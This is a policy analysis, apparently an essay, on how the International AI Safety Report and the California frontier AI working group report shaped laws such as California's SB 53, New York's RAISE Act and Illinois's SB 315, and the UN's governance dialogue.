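Wiener's testimony, in a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, leaves little doubt that the California report affected the bill. He probably didn't get the idea of requiring safety protocols from the report, because SB 1047 had already required them. More likely, he learned from it which version the governor might sign.

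The international report played a smaller part. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), begins with critics who think the evidence is too limited to justify regulation, and quotes the report in reply. The quoted passage warns against acting too early as well as too late. It addresses whether to regulate at all and does not support any particular clause. The analysis also uses the report's term "evidence dilemma" to describe Newsom's reasons for the veto, although the phrase does not appear in the passage it quotes from his message.

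The Brookings participants' claim about incident reporting is harder to assess. Tanner and colleagues withheld the speakers' names under the rules of the meeting, so readers cannot ask them which provision they meant. The committee's synopsis credits only the California report. The participants also said that the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. That would be a notable success for the report, but Tanner and colleagues do not identify the law.

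A recommendation can be dropped from a bill even when it has a powerful sponsor. In July the committee proposed annual independent audits from 2030 to implement the working group's advice on outside assessment. By September the bill no longer included the audits or whistleblower protections for contractors, and the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). The committee attributes these changes to efforts to address opponents' concerns. Anyone who had measured the report's influence in July would therefore have overestimated it.

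Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as California's law does.

According to Tanner and colleagues, New York and California coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Legislators may therefore have borrowed from each other, so the three laws shouldn't be counted as three successes for either report. So far, the evidence that the reports influenced the New York and Illinois laws is resemblance, the weakest of the four tests. A stronger claim would need committee papers and testimony like California's.

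### What stands in the way

American opposition to shared international rules is an obstacle because most of the leading developers are American. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, did speak in Geneva at working level, so *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) overstates the case when it refers to the "absence" of the United States there.

The American government does act on frontier AI at home. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. It expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues do not link the order to either international report, but it shows that a government can reject shared rules and still need evidence about dangerous models.

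The UN panel's report found that 118 countries are outside major AI governance discussions, according to Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* notes that only seven countries, all of them rich, belong to all the main initiatives. The Geneva meeting was a real improvement, since 163 of the UN's 193 members attended, which means at least 88 of those 118 countries must have sent someone. But fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so most have no obvious document in which to use the reports' findings.

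A lack of technical staff may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, because a ministry with nobody who can interpret a model evaluation will get little from a better report on evaluations. Lesotho's deputy prime minister told the Dialogue that countries cannot regulate AI effectively without technical expertise, and Cambodia asked for help in training regulators.

Rich countries have a similar problem. The American order gives the leading role to the Treasury and two security agencies, and only a consulting role to the standards institute that houses the federal AI testing centre. As a result, the people best able to judge the evidence may not make the decisions.

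### Whether recommendations would have helped

The UN panel probably gained acceptance more easily because its report made no recommendations. Two weeks before the report came out, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) told the co-chairs that countries needed "more neutral, accurate information". Luxembourg and Cambodia could both use a report that took no side, though they disagreed about regulation. In Geneva, Luxembourg's prime minister wanted binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short, while Cambodia's minister wanted governance that would not constrain AI's potential.

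But readers tend to supply the missing advice themselves, and the writers can't control what that advice is. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* states that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. A few lines later, it adds that uncertainty about AI's progress "highlights a further need" for developers and policymakers to manage risks. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, writes that the report "proposes" safeguards against cyberattacks.

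The larger problem is that nobody else has taken over the job. At the UN it falls to the Dialogue, but the first meeting produced only a summary. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and civil society have already documented many of the harms thoroughly, and that the difficulty now is acting on this knowledge. They want the Dialogue to work towards compulsory disclosure and enforceable limits. It may have little time, because its current mandate covers only one more meeting, in May 2027, while the panel's members serve for three years.

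On the available evidence, the report that made recommendations had more effect on legislation. Similarly, the UN panel exists partly because an advisory board appointed by Guterres recommended it in 2024.

The comparison is weak, however. The California group had a governor waiting for its advice and a senator who already wanted such a law. Guterres's board advised the organisation that had created it. The international writers had no such client. Both examples also come to mind because the advice succeeded, and a fair test would include reports whose recommendations nobody followed.

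The four tests favour reports that recommend measures. A researcher can match a recommendation to a clause in a bill, but a finding that persuades a minister to drop a bad idea produces no clause to match. The two reports also share writers, so some of the international report's influence may have reached California policymakers through the other report.

Bengio's team could get better evidence by asking governments. Before the next edition, it could ask each government with a nominee on the report's advisory panel which decisions on AI it expects to make and what it plans to do, then ask a year later what changed and why. Governments that nominated an adviser might exaggerate the report's usefulness, but their answers would also cover abandoned plans, which a search of laws and declarations would miss.
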